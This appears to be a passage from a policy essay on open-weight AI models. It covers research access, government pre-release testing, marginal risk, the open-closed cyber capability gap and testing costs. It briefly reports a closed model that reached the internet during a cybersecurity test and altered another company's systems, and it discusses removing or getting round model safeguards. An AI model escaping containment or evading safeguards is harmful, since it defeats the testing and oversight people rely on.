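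Depending on Chinese models also makes the supply less secure. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for half of the open-weight use in single-family papers, so a policy change by Alibaba or the Chinese government could affect thousands of studies. The US government could also interrupt the supply. US officials discussed a crackdown on Chinese AI after Kimi K3 appeared, and the White House's science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build it. A ban on using Chinese weights would hurt American researchers far more directly than SB 53 does, especially if American companies had stopped publishing comparable models by then.

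### Giving researchers access by other means

Legal protection for people who test closed models is probably the cheapest remedy. A legislature could require companies to offer the "safe harbor" that researchers asked for in 2024, which would stop them from suing good-faith testers or closing their accounts. This would help people who look for dangerous abilities or faulty safeguards in the strongest models, but it wouldn't let them examine the models' internals. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies should let users specify the exact version of a model, and should keep old versions available for a reasonable period, so that results can be repeated. They know of no company that guarantees this.

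Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, propose that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should have to publish a small "analog" whose internals researchers could study. The laboratory would have to release it within one to three months, under a permissive licence. The analog would be distilled from the original, with a similar design, the same training data and 0.5 to 5 percent of the parameters. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that means 14 to 140 billion parameters.

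They put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at about $93,000, which looks much too low. They budget 5,700 chip-hours for the main training, enough for about 170 billion tokens at the speed assumed earlier. But frontier models train on many trillions of tokens, and the analog is supposed to use the same data. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 chip-hours and cost about $1 million, which a company that spends over $100 million on the original could still easily afford. A more serious problem is that a small copy may not reproduce the behaviour that makes the original worth studying. Interpretability researchers would gain more from this rule than from any existing frontier law if the copy does reproduce it, but otherwise they might wrongly conclude that the original is safe.

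The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust exemption that the leading laboratories want from Congress so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. A laboratory that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations. Researchers could then plan a three-year project around the next release. The institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' own business, and that few may meet all these conditions. A laboratory that did not value the exemption could ignore the offer.

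Congress is considering a milder measure, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. It was introduced on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of American open models and to publish comparisons with models from foreign adversaries, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by Evans' office. The comparisons could warn researchers about hidden faults like the one in DeepSeek-R1. But the sponsor's summary doesn't mention requiring companies to publish weights or funding those that do.

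Hedlin proposes that the government commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to buying frontier open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, paying only on delivery. Closed laboratories could also sell open ones the right to train on their models' outputs. This would cost far more than any of the other proposals, but it deals most directly with the commercial reasons for keeping weights private, which repealing SB 53 would not change.

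## Whether open-weight models should face the same tests as closed ones

Governments have begun to test the most capable AI models before companies release them, and people disagree about whether those tests should cover open-weight models. Some would exempt them, as the White House reportedly did in August 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants compulsory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Others would hold open-weight models to a stricter standard, because nobody can undo their release.

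Testing requirements for open-weight models matter to independent researchers even if they never train a large model. A test could delay or stop the release of weights they want to use, and a small laboratory with an unusually good model might have to test it too.

### Whose models the White House left out

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review in which the government would test frontier models' cyber abilities before release. The order asked developers to submit models 30 days in advance and gave officials 60 days to finish a framework, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

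Officials described the framework to leading companies at a closed meeting on 4 August but did not publish it. People familiar with the plan told reporters that it left out open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* referred to Chinese models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) referred to American companies' models.

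According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the White House's AI review covers only closed American models that show state-of-the-art cyber abilities in benchmark tests. It therefore excludes open-weight American models and all Chinese models. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) also reported that the framework covered only the most powerful closed models, "at least for now".

The exclusion of open-weight models may have been brief. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level abilities. No one appears to have confirmed that it did include them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence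 Force, has since warned that open models can serve "nefarious" purposes, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports.

The administration probably wanted to help American companies compete with Chinese ones, which is a serious argument for an exemption. The US government cannot easily make a Chinese company submit a model for review, and researchers can often switch to Chinese weights. A review that delayed only American open models could therefore drive users to Chinese ones without making any dangerous ability harder to obtain. The government can also test an open model after release without the developer's help, as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, did with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. But testing after release cannot prevent a dangerous model from being released.

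MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to the exemption because the reasons for reviewing closed models also apply to open ones. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. That plan would have exempted the new version from review under the reported framework, although publishing a model's weights does nothing to prevent this kind of accident.

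### Marginal risk

People who would exempt open-weight models often argue that releasing them adds little to existing dangers. The added part is the marginal risk, which NTIA used in its 2024 report. For a single kind of disaster, it can be written as:

marginal risk = (P₁ − P₀) × D

P₁ is the probability of the disaster if the developer publishes the weights, P₀ is the probability if it does not, and D is the damage. Suppose a criminal group has a 2 percent chance of shutting down a hospital network with the tools it already has, and a 3 percent chance with a new open-weight model. If a shutdown costs $100 million, the marginal risk is $1 million, a third of the total risk after release.

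*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for assessing how much risk open models add. Under this framework, anyone who claims that open models are dangerous has to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and show what open models add to that risk. The paper concludes that existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, is insufficient to tell how much risk open models add. This is a reason to do better research, but it does not show that the models are safe.

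The answer also depends on what an analyst includes in P₀. A closed model may be able to plan the same attack on the hospital, but its developer can block the request or ban the user. An open model of equal ability may add a lot of risk because it offers the same help without those safeguards. It will seem to add none if the analyst assumes that criminals can already use the closed model freely.

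Small marginal risks can also add up. If each of ten releases raises the group's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, each adds little risk compared with the one before, but together they raise the chance from 2 to 5 percent. A regulator could instead compare every release with the risk on a fixed date, but it would then hold the tenth developer responsible for risks that the first nine created, and blocking the tenth model would not remove those risks.

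A careless company can therefore make everyone else's releases look safer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The second company can then truthfully say that publishing its own model would add little risk.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Evidence about cyberattacks has improved since 2024. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a four-to-seven-month gap by comparing two leading Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

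One test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other kind of test was a longer attack on a simulated company network. The main example had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber work. On this test, DeepSeek therefore trailed the best closed models by more than the headline figure.

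| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, cited by Özcan and colleagues | several kinds of task | 5 to 22 months |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of task a model can handle | about 4.4 months |

These estimates use different measures, so only the two AISI rows show a trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the general gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. A short gap can still mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

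AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, such as biology. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI could not predict whether open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen in April. If the same lag held, open models would match them between August and November 2026.

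The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July but before the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to The Decoder, K3 was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2. TechInformed reports that it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later published the weights.

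The gap is a good argument for exempting open models. If they usually trail by several months, a government that tests the best closed models will see most of the dangerous abilities before they appear in models anyone can download. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. But that time is useful only if defenders can fix enough in four months. A government that never tests open models also will not know if the gap has closed.

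### Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best example of defenders needing open weights. When closed models blocked their investigation, Hugging Face's staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Fortune (2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-driven analysis of more than 17,000 logged actions took hours rather than the usual days. It also reports that using the company's own machines kept the attacker's data and the stolen company credentials in-house. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

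The case is a strong argument for having some capable open models, but a weaker one for releasing every model untested. GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the frontier. A closed service could also have relaxed its safeguards for verified security staff, although that would have meant sending the data to an outside provider. Hugging Face itself wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But AISI found GLM-5.2 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time, so a strict limit on cyber ability might have kept it from the people who needed it.

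In reply to the July industry letter, Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main worry was biology. He wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme.

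This is a good reason to treat biology and cyberattacks differently. Someone who finds a software flaw can often write a fix within days and send it to millions of computers. Four to seven months is enough time to fix many such flaws, but not to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. A government might therefore accept an open model that is fairly good at hacking, but not one that gives real help with a pandemic virus.

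Amodei wants rigorous testing to settle which side benefits more. Tests can show what a model helps people do, but not how quickly hospitals would install a software fix or how soon a vaccine would be ready. A government would also have to estimate these before it could set a sensible limit.

### Testing what others could do with a model

Amodei has proposed testing all sufficiently capable models before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (those of a model acting against its developer's intentions). He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and wanted to use test results to decide whether a particular model was too risky. He also welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia.

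That exemption would depend on the model's capabilities rather than its developer. A start-up with a model as capable as the best would face the test even if it had little revenue. California's law places only light duties, if any, on such a company. Both approaches would exempt a university's small research model.

People often object that testing the safeguards of an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or training another model on their outputs. This reply is only partly convincing, since the developer of a closed model can restrict fine-tuning and close accounts.

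A better reply is to test the model without its safeguards, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Other developers have done less, or at least disclosed less. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of the time without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

Testers can judge every model by what a determined criminal could do with it after release. Only a closed model's filters and monitoring will reliably stay in place. An open model may therefore fail where an equally capable closed one passes, but only because it would be more dangerous in practice.

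If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add safeguards and try again. The developer of an open-weight model may have to remove dangerous material from the training data and retrain, or keep the weights private. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which might make open weights safer, but he does not claim that it has solved the problem.

MacCarthy would ban models that fail the tests. He expects American law to reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make banned models harder to find and use. Others object that law-abiding researchers would lose access while criminals abroad kept their copies. Both claims are probably right. A ban would deter casual misusers more than determined attackers, and it would need an exception for people who study dangerous models to make them safer.

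Testing would also need other countries' help. Amodei wrote that it would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest. MacCarthy argues that the United States would have more influence in talks about such cooperation if foreign companies had to pass its tests to sell there. He thinks the United States gives up that influence by exempting open models.

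### A stricter standard for releases nobody can undo

Some people want a stricter standard for open weights because even a good test can miss something. Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* how Anthropic switched off its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models worldwide after the export-control order of June 2026. No developer could do that with weights that people had already downloaded.

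Suppose a test has a 1 percent chance of missing an ability that would then cause $100 million of damage a month. If the developer of a closed model notices after two months and switches it off, the expected damage is 0.01 × 2 × $100 million, or $2 million. If an open model stays dangerous for 24 months, until defences catch up, the expected damage is $24 million. To bring that down to $2 million, the open model's test would have to be twelve times less likely to miss the ability.

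But if another company would have published an equally dangerous model four months later, this release adds only four months of damage, or $4 million. The open model is then twice as risky as the closed one, rather than twelve times. This reasoning fails if every company relies on it, because each then excuses its own release by pointing to the next company's. Researchers can also use an open model for years, and this lasting benefit should count in its favour.

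Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a model's degree of openness depends on evidence about its risks. A developer would publish the weights only with credible evidence that the risks could be effectively reduced, and would otherwise withhold them or restrict access. They argue that the absence of a disaster so far does not show that open models are safe, because clear evidence of harm may come too late.

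Giving different users different levels of access could be better for researchers than a choice between full release and none. For example, a biosecurity group might get the weights of a risky model under supervision, while the public could use it only through a service. But a hobbyist or an unknown doctoral student would have more trouble getting approval than a famous laboratory would. The student might also be unable to share a modified model with people who wanted to check the results.

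Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that no common standard exists for deciding when a model is safe enough to publish. If a developer had to prove that nobody could misuse its model, it could publish nothing useful. They also caution against treating all open models alike, since some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. A stricter standard makes the most sense for a few highly capable models, especially for biological risks, where defences are slow.

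### A small developer near the line

The computing for a cyber test need not cost much. AISI's 70 short tasks, with five attempts each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, use at most 875 million tokens. Ten attempts at the simulated network attack, at up to 100 million tokens each, use up to another billion. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, both tests would cost at most about $860.

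Most of the cost of testing is for staff. Someone has to design the tests, remove the model's safeguards for testing, interpret the results and keep them secure. Biological tests also need specialists whom a small laboratory is unlikely to employ. The Future Society forecast in 2023 that internal and external evaluation of a model trained with 10^25 operations would cost about €620,000 in total.

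The time a review takes could matter as much as the money it costs. If an open model has about four months before a better one replaces it, a 30-day review takes a quarter of that time. A large company can work on other products while it waits, but a start-up may have only one model to sell services around. MacCarthy considers the review voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls.

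A small developer would first have to know whether its model was close to the threshold for testing. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects that the government will not disclose the framework's criteria or which companies it covers. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were also largely left out of the preview other companies received. If the White House has since extended the review to open models, a start-up could be subject to rules that only its larger competitors have read.

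A published screening test would help by letting developers run a few cheap benchmarks themselves and submit a model for full testing only if it scored above a set level. Researchers who fine-tuned a tested model should not normally have to submit it again, since a thorough test of the original would already have covered what determined people could do by modifying it. This would spare thousands of small projects from testing.

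Nobody has settled who would pay for the tests. Amodei did not address the question, and the White House has published nothing. A start-up that trains a highly capable model with 4 × 10^25 operations spends about $56 million on the final run, at the price assumed earlier of $1.39 per 10^18 operations. If a full assessment costs $500,000, it would add about 1 percent to that cost. It would add almost 4 percent to the cost of a nonprofit's $14 million run, and 50 percent if better methods let someone train an equally capable model for $1 million.

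The government could pay instead, but its testing body is small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The U.S. body also had no permanent leader in November. Its whole budget would pay for 20 assessments at $500,000 each. Without more money or a fee on large developers, small laboratories could wait months for a test, and companies with their own evaluation teams would find it easier to prepare.

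Public funding would also be a good reason to publish the results, with dangerous details removed. Researchers could then check the tests and learn which weights were safe to build on. They cannot rely on this now, because the centre has stopped publishing its research.
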